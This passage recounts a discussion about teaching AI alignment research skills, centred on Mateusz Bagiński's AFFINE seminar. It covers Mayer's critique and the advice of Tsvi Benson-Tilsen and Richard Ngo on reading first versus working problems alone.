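Wentworth was the only person Mayer knew who had thought seriously about teaching research skills and tried it on a fairly large scale. Mayer complained that Wentworth's stream covered only a fraction of the necessary skills, but does not name the missing ones, so the complaint is hard to assess.

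Mateusz Bagiński, who was designing the programme, replied around February. He agreed that staying focused on the real problem is difficult, and said the organisers knew this and intended to teach this skill. The seminar and the two months after it would concentrate on understanding the problem. Those who did best would be the most promising candidates to learn the skills Mayer described. Reading existing work would also show which approaches predictably fail, and why. Bagiński did not expect most people to acquire the research skills, but thought that even a partial understanding would improve public debate and policy.

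Bagiński and Mayer disagree mainly about whether people should first read or work on the problem themselves. Bagiński wants people to read so that they don't waste effort on known dead ends, while Mayer worries that they will keep reading to avoid the problem. Mayer's experience partly supports Bagiński, because working everything out first is slow and Mayer valued language models for pointing out ideas Mayer had missed. But Bagiński did not explain how he would teach the skills, which was Mayer's main question.

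Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested giving participants time to think alone, perhaps on two-hour walks, and full credit for presenting a basic question they had kept thinking about, even without a publishable result. Such credit would reward the behaviour Mayer tries to encourage. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, cautioned that people who feel they must solve an extremely difficult problem are less likely to think of promising directions. He preferred to show them why alignment is interesting. His point also applies to Mayer's teaching, since a student whom Mayer keeps on a problem while they are stuck could become discouraged.

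A private funder paid for the seminar, called AFFINE, which the organisers scheduled for 28 April to 28 May. They expected to accept up to 30 people, and the mentors included Steven Byrnes, the main critic of Mayer's camp project. Around March, Mayer recommended that Bagiński use the seminar to learn which skills enable someone to do useful alignment research, so that he could try to work out how to teach them. Bagiński has since invited applications for another seminar, in southern Portugal in January 2027.
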